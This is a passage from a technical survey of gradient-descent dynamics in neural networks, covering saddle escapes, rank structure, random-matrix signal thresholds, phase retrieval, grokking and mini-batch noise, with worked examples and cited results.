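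Their proof replaces ReLU with a very slightly smoothed version and requires an odd number of input dimensions, which they consider a technical restriction. They also argue that the four directions remain the only important ones for the rest of training. That argument relies on an unproved assumption about how a four-unit network converges, though their simulations support it.

### When alignment prevents the network from fitting the data

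Early alignment can leave a network without the directions it needs later. Boursier and Flammarion proved this for a family of data sets with three points. One of these data sets has inputs (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1), with targets 1, 0.1 and 1. Two ReLU units can fit it exactly with the function max(0, 0.1 − x) + max(0, x/0.9), where x is the first coordinate.

All the targets are positive, so G is never negative. Its only maximum is in the direction of the average of target times input, which is (0, 0.7). For example, a unit with w = (1, 0) is active only on the third input. Its D is (0.3, 0.33), so it turns upwards, becomes active on the second input and then on the first, and settles at (0, 1). Every unit that has a positive outgoing weight and starts active on at least one input ends up there. Units with negative outgoing weights shrink instead.

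The positive-output units are now active on all three inputs, so the network behaves like a linear model on these data. As the units grow, their combined output approaches the least-squares fit, which is the constant 0.7. The remaining errors, target minus output, are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3.

To see why training stops there, replace the targets in G with these errors:

R(w) = ⅓[0.3·max(0, w·x₁) − 0.6·max(0, w·x₂) + 0.3·max(0, w·x₃)].

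A small positive-output unit can lower the loss only if it points in a direction where R is positive, and a small negative-output unit only if it points where R is negative. The middle input is halfway between the other two and ReLU is convex, so R is never negative and no small negative-output unit can lower the loss. R is positive in some directions, such as (1, 0), where it equals 0.09. A positive-output unit pointing that way would grow and reduce the loss, but all active positive-output units have already turned to (0, 1), where R is zero.

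Boursier and Flammarion prove that the network converges to the least-squares fit for any number of hidden units, as long as ε is below a fixed threshold. Adding units doesn't help because the new ones turn to (0, 1) as well. In an experiment on similar data, the units had aligned by about step 3,000, and the network was still at the linear fit after two million steps.

This is consistent with theorems by Chizat and Bach and by Wojtowytsch, which show that infinitely wide networks reach the lowest possible loss, because those theorems require the units to keep covering every direction throughout training. Smooth activations preserve this coverage, and so does ReLU with an infinite data set. But with ReLU and only three examples, all the positive-output units in a wide range of directions can leave that range within a finite time.

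Maennel and colleagues had already noticed that a network can become equivalent to a single unit when all the targets are positive. They expected realistic starting weights to leave every sector with some small units that could grow later. In Boursier and Flammarion's example, this doesn't happen below the threshold.

The failure depends on the starting weights and the activation. Boursier and Flammarion assume that |a| is at least |w| for every unit, which prevents the outgoing weights from changing sign. If some units start with |a| below |w|, their outgoing weights can change sign during alignment, and the network then fits these three points. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, also avoids the failure here if the network is wide enough for the chosen ε. However, on another data set, training from small weights without the condition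 on |a| still failed, and the final network was equivalent to one with five units when eight were needed. There is no general theorem about how often such failures occur.

### Telling saddles from local minima

A network that stops improving may be near a saddle that it will eventually leave, or at a local minimum. Wu, Şimşek and Ged found a test to distinguish the two that works even at kinks, where the loss isn't differentiable (*Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, 2025). They call a point stationary if the loss doesn't initially fall in any direction, and they look for hidden units they call escape neurons.

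In a network with one output, an escape neuron has an outgoing weight of zero and no correlation with the remaining errors, but would gain one if its incoming weights turned slightly. Turning the incoming weights alone changes nothing because the outgoing weight is zero, and changing the outgoing weight alone has no first-order effect on the loss. But if the incoming weights turn by a small amount δ and the outgoing weight changes by δ with the right sign, the loss falls by an amount proportional to δ². In the smallest linear network, the term −c·ab creates a descent direction in the same way.

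Wu and colleagues prove that a stationary point without escape neurons is a local minimum. If the network has one output, a stationary point with an escape neuron is never a local minimum.

We can apply this test to the three-point example. If every unit starts with |a| equal to |w|, some units can shrink to zero as training converges. A unit at zero is an escape neuron because it could turn towards (1, 0), so the network converges to a saddle. If |a| starts strictly above |w|, then a² − |w|² stays positive and no outgoing weight can reach zero. The network then has no escape neurons and converges to a local minimum. Boursier and Flammarion reached the same conclusion by a different calculation. Exact equality has probability zero if the two layers are drawn independently, so the network typically converges to the local minimum.

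The test also limits how a network can leave later saddles. Since a² − |w|² is conserved, a unit that starts near zero can have a tiny outgoing weight only if its incoming weights are tiny too. As ε goes to zero, the flow can therefore approach only saddles where at least one unit has all its weights at zero, and it can leave them only if small units grow. Large units that share a direction cannot start the escape by splitting apart, though they can in some other models.

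Kumar and Haupt had already shown that the small units align at saddles of this form as they do at the origin, with the remaining errors in place of the targets. Their proof assumes that the large weights stay close to the saddle for long enough.

Wu and colleagues illustrated the sequence with a network of 50 hidden units trained on five points. The loss curve had three plateaus. The network left the first at about step 42,000 and the second at about step 152,000, and each time a group of small units grew. On the third plateau, no small unit was active on any input, so it is a local minimum according to the test. Random perturbations of the weights there never lowered the loss.

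### Deep networks: escape directions and their speeds

In a deep network, the units share weights and no longer move independently, so each unit no longer has its own function G. *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (2024) studies alignment in this setting, while Bantzis and colleagues examine the fastest way out of the saddle.

They define an escape direction as a weight vector ρ of length √L at which the gradient of F is sρ, for some positive s. The number s is its escape speed. Weights that start along ρ move outwards in a straight line. If θ = mρ, then

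dm/dt = s·m^(L−1),

which is the equation for a chain of L small scalar layers, with s in place of κΓ. The speed also equals F(ρ), so the optimal escape direction is the one with the largest F at this length. In a two-layer ReLU network with one output, the optimal speed is the largest value of |G| on the unit sphere.

In a deep linear network, the optimal speed is s₁, the largest singular value of C, at any depth. In a ReLU network, extra layers never reduce the optimal speed and may increase it. Bantzis and colleagues prove this by building a deeper network from a shallower one. They keep only the best unit in the last hidden layer and insert layers that pass its output on with a weight of one. That output is never negative, so the extra ReLUs don't change it. Each inserted layer adds one to the squared length of the weights, which the definition of ρ accounts for.

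### Why the later layers are close to rank one

In linear networks, every layer has rank one during the first escape if C has a single largest singular value. For ReLU networks, Bantzis and colleagues prove an approximate version that gets stronger in later layers. Let ℓ be the layer's position, counted from the input. In the optimal escape direction, the share of the layer's squared singular values that lies outside the largest one is at most

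8c/(√ℓ − c), for ℓ > c².

The second singular value is therefore at most of order ℓ^(−1/4) times the first. The same bound applies to the layer's activations and to the fraction of the signal that its ReLUs remove, so later layers are also closer to linear. The constant is c = K√(2·log K), where K is the norm of the inputs times the norm of the loss gradients at zero output, divided by the optimal speed. Each norm is the square root of a sum of squares over the training set.

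The proof has two steps. First, with the total length of the weights fixed, a layer passes on the strongest signal when its input activations have rank one, and loses some signal when they are spread over several directions. A fast escape requires a strong signal at the output, so the activations can be far from rank one at only a few layers. Second, once the activations are nearly rank one at some layer, the optimal weights are nearly rank one from that layer on.

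The final bound is very loose. If c = 1, it falls below 100% only after layer 81. The first step alone gives a much tighter bound, although it doesn't identify which layers satisfy it. If K = 16, at least half of the layers in a 100-layer network have no more than 11% of their squared activations outside the top direction. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the trend with depth than for the structure of any network in use.

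Networks trained on MNIST showed the trend at ordinary depths. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network from small weights. After the first escape, every layer had one dominant singular value, and this was clearest in layers four to six. A second appeared towards the end of training.

### A first layer of rank two

The first layers can have rank higher than one even in the optimal escape direction. Bantzis and colleagues give an example with a three-layer network and eight evenly spaced points on the unit circle, whose targets alternate between 1 and −1. If every layer has rank one, the network can only compute a multiple of a single ReLU unit. The best such unit points at one of the eight inputs. It outputs 1 on that input and 0.707 on each of its two neighbours, which have the opposite target, so the speed is 2 × 0.707 − 1 = 0.414.

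Four units in the first layer can do better. With incoming weights (½, 0), (0, ½), (−½, 0) and (0, −½), and second-layer weights of ½, −½, ½ and −½, the second hidden layer computes

max(0, ¼(|x₁| − |x₂|)).

This is ¼ at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and zero at the other six points. Those two points have the same target, so with the right sign in the last layer the speed is ½, which is 21% faster. The first weight matrix has rank two, and the other two have rank one. For this data set, K is 16 at a speed of ½, so c is about 38. Unless extra depth raises the speed, the theorem would apply only after about layer 1,400.

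Bantzis and colleagues also checked whether training finds the faster direction. They ran gradient descent on F while holding the length of the weights fixed, and wider networks found the faster direction more often. They conjecture that sufficiently wide networks generally find the optimal direction. In the worst case, the network may need to be extremely wide, since finding the optimal direction is NP-hard even for shallow networks.

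The theorem describes the optimal direction, but it does not prove that gradient descent takes it or cover what happens after the first escape. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that the network then passes a series of saddles with increasing bottleneck rank, which is the smallest number of dimensions the function can be squeezed through at some intermediate step. To prove this, they would need to show that the nearly rank-one layers stay that way until the next saddle. In linear networks, this follows from a conserved relation between whole weight matrices, but ReLU networks generally conserve only a weaker relation that balances each unit's incoming and outgoing weights separately. In the MNIST experiments, the plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four, so Bantzis and colleagues suggest that clear saddle-to-saddle dynamics in ReLU networks may require depth as well as small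 starting weights.

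## How strong must the signal be to stand out from sampling noise?

The network learns the largest singular values of C first, but C is an average over a finite training set. If the targets contain random errors, these don't average out completely, so C equals the true input-output correlation plus a random matrix. The random matrix has its own singular values, and near the saddle gradient descent amplifies both matrices in the same way. The fastest-growing direction may therefore be partly or entirely noise.

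### When a signal separates from the noise

Suppose the true correlation has a single mode of strength s, and the noise is a large N × N matrix whose entries are independent Gaussians with variance 1/N. The singular values of the noise alone fill the range from 0 to 2. If s is below 1, adding the signal leaves the largest singular value at 2, and its singular vectors are almost perpendicular to the true ones. If s is above 1, one singular value separates from the rest, and its vectors point partly along the true ones. This change is called the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who described it in 2005 for a related class of random matrices.

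The calculation is shortest for a symmetric matrix M = s·vvᵀ + G, where v is a unit vector and G is a random matrix whose eigenvalues fill the range from −2 to 2. If w is an eigenvector of M with an eigenvalue λ above 2, then

(λ − G)w = s(v·w)v.

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of λ − G, and then by vᵀ, gives

1/s = vᵀ(λ − G)⁻¹v.

In a large matrix, the right-hand side is the average of 1/(λ − γ) over the eigenvalues γ of G, which works out as (λ − √(λ² − 4))/2. This equals 1 at λ = 2 and falls as λ increases. The equation therefore has a solution above 2 only if s is greater than 1, and the solution is

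λ = s + 1/s, with squared overlap (v·w)² = 1 − 1/s².

The same two formulas hold for the singular values and singular vectors of a square matrix. A signal of strength 2 gives an outlier at 2.5, and the squared overlap between the outlier's singular vectors and the true ones is 0.75.

If the inputs are whitened and the targets have random errors of standard deviation σ, averaging over n examples leaves noise with variance σ²/n in each entry of C. The signal stands out from this noise only if s is above σ√(N/n), so detecting a signal half as strong takes four times as many examples.

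We can combine these formulas with the ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) law by taking the outlier as s₁ and the edge of the noise as s₂ = 2. The last two columns of the table show the result, which is an illustration rather than a theorem.

| True strength s | Outlier | Squared overlap | Leading noise weight when the signal weight reaches 1, for ε = 0.001 | ε needed to reduce it to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | none | 0 | – | – |
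| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 10⁻⁶¹ |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 10⁻¹³ |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The distance between the outlier and the noise is (s − 1)²/s, which is tiny just above the threshold, so weak signals require much smaller initial weights. Many noise directions also grow to a size similar to that of the leading noise direction. For s = 2 and a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, about 90 are within a factor of e of the leading one when the signal escapes.

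Making the initial weights smaller helps separate the outlier from the other directions, but it does not correct the outlier's own singular vectors, which noise tilts away from the true directions. For s = 2, a quarter of each vector's squared length is orthogonal to the true direction at any initial scale. Only more data or cleaner targets can reduce this tilt.

### Early stopping in noisy linear networks

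In *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, Lampinen and Ganguli (2018) used these formulas to predict the test error of linear networks throughout training. A low-rank linear network generates the targets, and a second network learns by gradient descent from those targets plus Gaussian noise. In their simplest case, the second network starts with small weights aligned with the singular vectors of the noisy C. Each mode then follows the logistic curve, so the network learns the outliers first, and both training and test error fall. Once it starts to learn the noise, the training error keeps falling but the test error rises.

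Suppose a 100 × 100 matrix has a single mode of strength 2, and test error is scaled so that predicting zero everywhere scores 1. Training pulls the mode's amplitude towards 2.5, its value in the noisy data, where the error from this mode alone is 0.69. Because the learned direction is tilted, the best amplitude is only 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, which gives a test error of 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. If training continues until the network has also fitted all the noise, the test error reaches about 25, because the squared entries of the noise sum to about 100 and those of the signal sum to 4.

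If all amplitudes start at 10⁻⁶, the signal reaches its best amplitude at time 3.0 and the strongest noise modes are half learned at time 3.6. If they start at 10⁻¹², these times become 5.8 and 7.1, so smaller initial weights leave a longer interval for stopping training.

The lowest test error depends on the strength of the signal, not on the number of hidden units, as long as there are enough units to represent the signal. Simulations with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 50 outputs closely matched the theory. Random starting weights delayed learning because the weights first had to align. The delay was slight in networks with one hidden layer and much longer in networks with three, but the lowest test errors were almost the same. Networks with leaky ReLU units also improved in stages and then overfitted, but they began to overfit earlier than linear networks, especially when they were deeper.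 Lampinen and Ganguli suggest that in a nonlinear network, a noise mode can grow along with a strong signal mode even when the two are perpendicular.

The theory also explains why networks fit random labels more slowly than real ones. A signal of strength 10 in a 100 × 100 matrix gives an outlier at 10.1. If we replace the targets with random numbers of the same total variance, the outlier disappears and the edge of the noise moves only from 2 to 2.8. The first drop in training error then takes about three times as long to appear.

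When the noisy C contains several signals, gradient descent with early stopping cannot capture them all at their best amplitudes, because the strongest overshoots before the weakest has grown. Lampinen and Ganguli describe an alternative that computes the singular values directly, discards those within the noise, and shrinks each of the rest to its best amplitude. In their model, its test error is never higher than that of gradient descent, and is usually lower.

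Learning two related tasks together can reveal a signal that is too weak to detect in either task alone. For a task with 100 inputs and 50 outputs, the threshold is 0.84, so a signal of strength 0.8 is lost in the noise. If two such tasks have signals along the same input direction, a network trained on both has 100 outputs and a threshold of 1, but the combined signal has strength 0.8 × √2 = 1.13, which exceeds the threshold.

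### Targets with no linear signal

For some targets, C is zero even with unlimited data. Let the inputs be d independent standard Gaussians and let the target be f(θ·x), where θ is an unknown unit vector. If f(z) = z², C is zero and the network must learn θ from higher-order correlations. The signal from these is very weak at the start, when the weights' overlap with θ is only about 1/√d.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, classified such targets by a number they call the information exponent. They train a single unit with the same f and a weight vector of length one, using squared error and one new example per step. Averaged over all the data, the loss depends only on the overlap m between the weight vector and θ:

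loss = constant − 2(c₁²m + c₂²m² + c₃²m³ + …).

The numbers c₁, c₂, … are the coefficients of f when it is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ multiply z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, each divided by a constant. The information exponent k is the lowest power of m whose coefficient is not zero. ReLU and sigmoid functions have k = 1, z² has k = 2, and z³ − 3z has k = 3. The function z³ has k = 1 because it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, which includes a multiple of z.

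While m is small, the lowest power dominates, and gradient flow gives

dm/dt ∝ m^(k−1).

This is the equation for a chain with k small layers, but with a starting value of 1/√d instead of ε. The search therefore takes time proportional to log d if k = 2, and to d^((k−2)/2) if k is 3 or more. The weights' overlap with θ has to grow, so scaling up the weights, which are not small here, would not help.

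Training on single examples adds random error to each step. The step size must be small enough to keep the accumulated error below the initial overlap, which raises the number of steps further. Each step uses one new example, so training needs as many examples as steps. Up to logarithmic factors, this is about d examples for k = 1 or 2, and about d^(k−1) for k of 3 or more. With fewer examples, the overlap stays close to zero throughout training.

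When k is at least 2, this initial search uses almost all the data. Once the overlap has reached a fixed size, the rest of training takes a number of examples proportional to d for any k. In simulations with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues used 100 examples per dimension for z² and 30,000 per dimension for z³ − 3z, and the overlap stayed near zero for most of that time. When the overlap started at 0.5, training took fewer than 500 examples per dimension for both functions, and the curves closely followed the prediction for unlimited data.

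The exponent depends on the trained unit as well as the target. If the target is z² − 1 and the unit is linear, they have no Hermite polynomial in common, so the average loss is flat and no amount of data helps. A network with varied units may avoid this, but the theory covers only a single unit trained on each example once.

### Finding XOR among many inputs

The XOR pattern shows how irrelevant inputs weaken a signal. With two inputs, the kink in ReLU gives each unit a first-order signal even though C is zero. If there are instead d inputs, each randomly 1 or −1, and the label −x₁x₂ depends only on the first two, a random unit has only about 1/√d of its length along those two directions.

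Two inputs with opposite values of x₁ and x₂ but the same values in all other coordinates have the same label. If a unit is active on both inputs or on neither, their contributions to its gradient in the (x₁, x₂) plane cancel. A contribution remains only when flipping x₁ and x₂ switches the unit on or off, which happens with probability proportional to the share of the unit's weights that lies in that plane. The gradient in the plane is therefore proportional to the signal the unit already has, so the signal grows exponentially.

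*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) shows that, for a unit with balanced weights and a positive outgoing weight, the component along (1, −1) initially grows as e^(0.4t), while the component along (1, 1) shrinks at the same rate. If the outgoing weight is negative, the two directions swap roles. The growing component takes about 1.25·log d units of time to go from 1/√d to order one, or 11.5 for d = 10,000. During most of this signal-finding phase, the network's output is small, the units evolve almost independently, and their total length hardly changes.

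In the signal-heavy phase that follows, the signal makes up most of the weights in a substantial fraction of the units. The incoming and outgoing weights now speed up each other's growth as they get larger, so these units outgrow the ones without a signal. The outputs of the four groups of units also become more equal, because the group with the weakest output has the largest remaining errors and grows fastest. If the outgoing weights were fixed, units without a signal could grow at a comparable rate, and the proof would fail.

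When mini-batch gradient descent trains both layers together, the network learns XOR from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, whereas it would need about d² in the lazy regime. Glasgow calls the result near-optimal because no method that treats all directions in input space alike can do much better than d. The proof requires more than d new examples at every step and input coordinates of exactly 1 or −1. Glasgow expects the first phase to carry over to Gaussian inputs but knows of no direct way to extend the second, where unequal groups could push the signal in the wrong direction.

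### Phase retrieval and the Hessian

The results for XOR and the information exponent assume new examples at every step. Practitioners usually reuse a fixed training set, and the weights then become correlated with its noise. Most of the precise results for reused data concern phase retrieval, where y = (θ·x)². Even when the targets are exact, sampling noise remains because the training set contains finitely many random inputs.

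A common way to estimate θ is to compute the top eigenvector of the matrix

(1/n) Σ T(yᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where T is a function that limits the influence of very large targets. This matrix has its own BBP transition. With the best choice of T, the top eigenvector achieves weak recovery once the number of examples per input dimension, n/d, exceeds 0.5. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can succeed with less, so they call 0.5 the algorithmic threshold.

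Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, asked how close gradient descent comes to this limit. They train only the first layer of a two-layer network on Gaussian inputs, using the whole training set at every step. The target depends on the input only along a few unknown directions, which they divide into easy and hard. A direction is hard if the average input along it is zero even when we know the target and the input along all the other relevant directions. For example, if swapping z₁ and z₂ never changes the target, we may be able to infer their sum from it, but not which is larger. The sum is then easy and the difference is hard. In phase retrieval the only relevant direction is hard, because y does not depend on the sign of θ·x.

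Gradient descent learns easy directions within a fixed number of steps, however large d is, but Montanari and Wang prove that it learns nothing about hard directions in that time. The weights move and the network partly overfits its training set, yet the overlap between the weights and the hard directions tends to zero as d grows. The gradient then becomes small, and the network is near a saddle that it can leave only through the curvature of the loss.

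For a single unit, the Hessian after t steps is

H(t) = (1/n) Σ gᵢ(t)xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ(t) depends on the target and the current output for example i. This has the same form as the matrix above, but the architecture, loss and training history determine the weighting of the examples. When n/d is above a threshold that depends on t, H(t) has a negative eigenvalue separate from the rest, and its eigenvector has a nonzero overlap with the hard direction. Below the threshold, none of the lowest eigenvectors has such an overlap. The threshold is almost always higher than the best possible one, because nothing in training chooses the weighting to make the signal visible.

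In the simplest case, the activation is quadratic near zero and the weights start small enough that gradient descent performs power iteration on the Hessian at the origin. With squared error, this Hessian weights each example in proportion to its target, as the matrix A does for quadratic units. A few very large targets can then dominate the Hessian and leave its spectrum without a clear edge. The theorem therefore assumes a loss with a bounded slope, such as the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

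Montanari and Wang calculated the threshold for one GeLU unit with the Huber loss and a random starting vector of length one. The threshold is about 4.35 examples per dimension at the start, 5.85 after ten steps and 6.05 in the limit of many steps. It rises because training changes the errors that weight the examples. For a second activation, which is quadratic near zero and levels off for large inputs, the threshold rises from 2.0 to 3.6.

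They then trained both units in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, with 60 runs per setting, and counted a run as successful if the final overlap was at least 0.5. The success rate rose from near zero to near one around 6 examples per dimension for GeLU and around 3.6 for the other activation, as predicted. So a GeLU unit needs about twelve times as much data as the algorithmic threshold. Starting from the best spectral estimate instead of a random vector reduced the data needed about fivefold, which suggests most of the extra data is needed to find the signal.

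Montanari and Wang prove when the outlier appears after any fixed number of steps, as n and d go to infinity together. Assuming the early dynamics settle down, they also derive the threshold's limit at late times. But an overlap of 1/√d takes time proportional to log d to grow, which exceeds any fixed number of steps as d goes to infinity. Simulations support the hypothesis that gradient descent follows the outlier and learns the hard direction, but no one has proved it yet. The theory covers single units and very wide layers but not networks with a few units.

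### Grokking as a delayed escape

Some networks fit their training data long before their performance on new data abruptly improves. Researchers call this grokking, after a 2022 report on networks trained on small algorithmic data sets. The same pattern appears in phase retrieval when n/d is moderately above the threshold. The unit first fits part of the noise in its training set, so the training loss falls but the test loss doesn't. Meanwhile, its overlap with θ grows exponentially from about 1/√d, which is too small to affect the output. The test loss drops when the overlap reaches order one.

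The time this takes is roughly log d divided by twice the size of the negative eigenvalue. Near the threshold that eigenvalue is barely separated from the rest, so the wait is longest there. Montanari and Wang trained a GeLU unit on 5,000-dimensional inputs with different amounts of data:

| Examples per dimension | Approximate step at which the overlap rises | Gap between training and test loss |
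|---|---|---|
| 5 | never | stays |
| 10 | 300 | large, then closes |
| 15 | 100 | moderate, then closes |
| 50 | early | negligible |

With 50 examples per dimension there is too little noise to overfit, so the improvement on new data is not delayed. Grokking therefore appears only in an intermediate range of training-set sizes. This fully explains the pattern in one simple model, except that the link between the outlier and the training dynamics is unproved. It doesn't show what causes grokking in the networks of the original report, which had structured inputs and many more layers of weights.

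### A direction that appears and then disappears

The threshold rises during training, so if n/d lies between its initial and final values, the Hessian points towards the signal at first but not later. Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, studied this in phase retrieval with methods from statistical physics. They fix the length of the weight vector and divide each squared error in the loss by 1 + y to limit the effect of large targets. They found three regimes.

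Below 1.13 examples per dimension, the Hessian at a random start contains no information about θ, and gradient flow ends in a poor minimum. Between 1.13 and 6.55, the Hessian's lowest eigenvector initially overlaps with θ. As the loss falls, this eigenvector rotates away, the curvature towards θ becomes positive, and the flow again gets stuck. Above 6.55, the states where the flow would get stuck are saddles with one direction of negative curvature, which points towards θ, so the flow escapes.

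These regimes are exact only in infinitely many dimensions. The overlap takes a time of order log d to grow, and in the infinite limit the useful direction disappears before then. In practice log d is small, and raising d from a thousand to a million only doubles it, so the overlap can become large before the direction disappears. Bonnaire and colleagues recovered θ in a run with 2,048 dimensions and 3.1 examples per dimension, less than half the data the theory requires. The benefit fades only logarithmically with d, so it should persist at any size people can simulate.

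Runs at d = 2,000 may therefore succeed well below the threshold for infinite d without contradicting the theory. In Montanari and Wang's GeLU example, the initial and final thresholds are much closer, at 4.35 and 6.05, which probably explains why their simulations agree so well with the limit. They also note that the earlier physics calculation is qualitatively right but not exact in general.

Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, tested the infinite limit at moderate size. They ran gradient descent in 512 dimensions but held the overlap at a chosen value for an initial period, so that the run could not exploit the early direction. After they released it, runs that started with zero overlap began to succeed at close to the predicted amount of data. The prediction came from a separate calculation, which estimates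 how many local minima the loss has and how much data makes a typical one unstable towards θ. Other bad minima may still exist at that point, so gradient descent can succeed before all of them have gone. The calculation is not fully rigorous, but it also matched the measured Hessian spectra closely.

### Does a wider network need less data?

Extra hidden units can make the signal detectable with fewer examples. Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, extended phase retrieval to networks with several quadratic units and calculated how many examples it takes for the Hessian at a random start to contain information about the target. Their loss divides each squared error by *a* + *y*, where *a* is an adjustable constant. For a target with one unit, the threshold approaches (*a* + 1)/2 examples per dimension as the trained network becomes very wide. When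 *a* is close to zero, this is about 0.5, the algorithmic threshold.

The choice of loss affects the threshold as much as the width does. With a = 1, the value Bonnaire and colleagues use, the threshold approaches 1 for very wide networks, compared with 1.13 for a single unit. Adding units can raise the threshold slightly for some values of a.

Width also makes the overlap jump from zero to a nonzero value at the threshold, whereas it grows continuously for the square random matrix at the start of this section. The jump occurs because the density of eigenvalues falls off extremely gradually at the edge of the spectrum. A matrix of finite size has hardly any eigenvalues in this thin tail, so the outlier becomes visible earlier than it would in the infinite limit. In simulations the signal therefore appears with less data than the formula requires, and the correction again shrinks only logarithmically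 with dimension. After allowing for it, Annesi and colleagues estimate that extra units always help at realistic sizes.

These thresholds apply only at the start of training. Training can later destroy a direction that was visible at the start, as it does in the single-unit case. Annesi and colleagues leave open whether width also reduces the amount of data needed later to keep gradient descent from getting stuck.

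## Do mini-batch noise and the choice of optimiser change the escape?

Gradient flow follows the exact slope of the loss over the whole training set. Most networks instead train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope at each step from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training data. The error in this estimate is the gradient noise. Unlike the sampling noise in C, it changes at every step, so it could average out over time. Whether it does near a saddle depends on how the noise varies with the weights.

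### Noise that vanishes at the saddle

Suppose a weight grows at rate s away from a saddle, and each gradient contains an independent random error of standard deviation σ. The errors push the weight off the saddle, and the growth then amplifies them. After a time of about 1/s, the weight behaves as if it had started at a distance of about σ√(η/(2s)), where η is the step size. With s = σ = 1 and η = 0.01, this distance is 0.07, so the weight typically reaches one by about time 2.6 even if it starts exactly at the saddle. Such noise limits the length of the plateau, however small ε is.

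Mini-batch noise does not help gradient descent leave the saddle at zero. In the smallest network, f(x) = abx, a single example contributes (y − abx)x·b to the growth of a. The factor b multiplies the whole expression, including its random part. When both weights are zero, every example has a zero gradient, so no choice of mini-batch can move the weights.

*Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a saddle Type-I if the gradient noise persists there, and Type-II if the noise vanishes in every direction along which the loss does not curve upwards. The paper shows that the point where a network's weights are all zero is either a local minimum or a Type-II saddle, for any data and any differentiable loss. Many theorems about SGD escaping from saddles don't apply at this point because they assume persistent noise. In an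 experiment with ReLU networks, every run began to leave a Type-I saddle immediately, while runs near a Type-II saddle began to escape only after a long delay.

### Growing on average, shrinking in practice

With two small layers, each step near the saddle multiplies the weights by a random factor. Suppose this factor is 2 or 0.1, with equal chance. The average factor is 1.05, so the average weight across many runs grows by 5% per step. But a typical run has about as many small factors as large ones, and one of each multiplies the weight by 0.2. After ten steps, the average is 1.63 times the starting weight, while the median is 0.0003 times. Only about 5% of runs end above their starting value, and most of the average comes from the one run in 1,024 that doubles at every step.

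The typical run depends on the average logarithm of the factor, which is −0.8 per step in this example. Let h be the growth rate that the current mini-batch gives, so that a step multiplies the weight by 1 + ηh. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the weight converges to the saddle exactly when the average of log|1 + ηh| is negative. For small steps, this average is close to ηs − ½η²⟨h²⟩, where s is the average of h. SGD therefore falls back into the saddle when

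η > 2s/⟨h²⟩.

The right-hand side is a signal-to-noise ratio for the gradient. Full-batch gradient descent would escape the same saddle at any step size.

Ziyin and colleagues analyse the two-weight network trained on two equally likely examples. Suppose, for illustration, that xy, the product of input and target, is 1 for one example and −0.8 for the other, so that c = 0.1. Near zero, a mini-batch of one example multiplies a + b by 1 + ηxy and a − b by 1 − ηxy. Since c is positive, a + b should grow and a − b should shrink.

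| Step size η | a + b | a − b | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | grows | shrinks | escape in the right direction |
| 0.25 to 1.46 | shrinks | shrinks | convergence to the saddle |
| 1.46 to 1.71 | shrinks | grows | escape in the wrong direction |
| above 1.71 | grows | grows | instability |

With mini-batches of two examples, the first threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.48, because averaging halves the variance of the noise.

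The average squared distance from the saddle cannot show this trapping, because it grows for almost every starting point near any saddle. This growth comes from the same rare runs that dominated the average in the first example. Ziyin and colleagues therefore had to track the probability that a run ends close to the saddle.

Ziyin and colleagues also tested the theory on larger networks. They trained linear and tanh networks to reproduce their 200 inputs, with noise added to the targets, and the step size at which the networks began to lose rank agreed with the prediction. ResNet-18 image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10 with some labels replaced at random, showed a similar pattern in the number of weights that shrank to zero. The researchers suggest that this effect may be why transformers need a warm-up, an initial period of small steps. This fits the formula, in which smaller steps favour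 the signal.

The trapping in this example requires two small layers. If three small layers share a positive value w, a step on one training example multiplies w by 1 + ηxy·w, so h is xy·w and the condition for convergence to the saddle becomes η > 2c/(⟨(xy)²⟩w). The right-hand side grows without limit as w shrinks, so at any fixed step size the noise cannot hold the weights arbitrarily close to zero. The noise doesn't shorten the plateau either. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (Corlouer and Mace, 2024) shows that, for models that are linear in their inputs, the covariance of the gradient noise near a critical point is proportional to the Hessian, so SGD has almost no noise along flat directions. In toy models with one or two weights, runs stopped on lines of degenerate minima and stayed there. The Hessian is also zero at the saddle at zero in a deep network, although that saddle is not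 a minimum.

### Deep linear networks keep their order

Corlouer and colleagues added gradient noise to the equations for the modes of a linear network and found a much milder effect. They assume balanced and aligned weights, whitened Gaussian inputs, and new examples at every step. They also take the limit of small steps, in which SGD becomes a continuous random process. With two layers, the amplitude A of each mode follows the logistic equation plus noise. Apart from a small extra drift, the only new term is a random one, whose variance per unit of time is

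(4η/B)·(2(s − A)² + σ²)·A².

Here B is the number of examples in a mini-batch, and σ is now the standard deviation of the random errors in the targets. The factor A² makes the noise vanish at the saddle. If the targets are exact, the factor (s − A)² makes it vanish again once the network has learned the mode. The noise peaks in between, at A = s/2 for two layers and 0.6s for four. A peak in the gradient noise along a mode is therefore a sign that the network has learned about half of that mode and will soon learn the rest.

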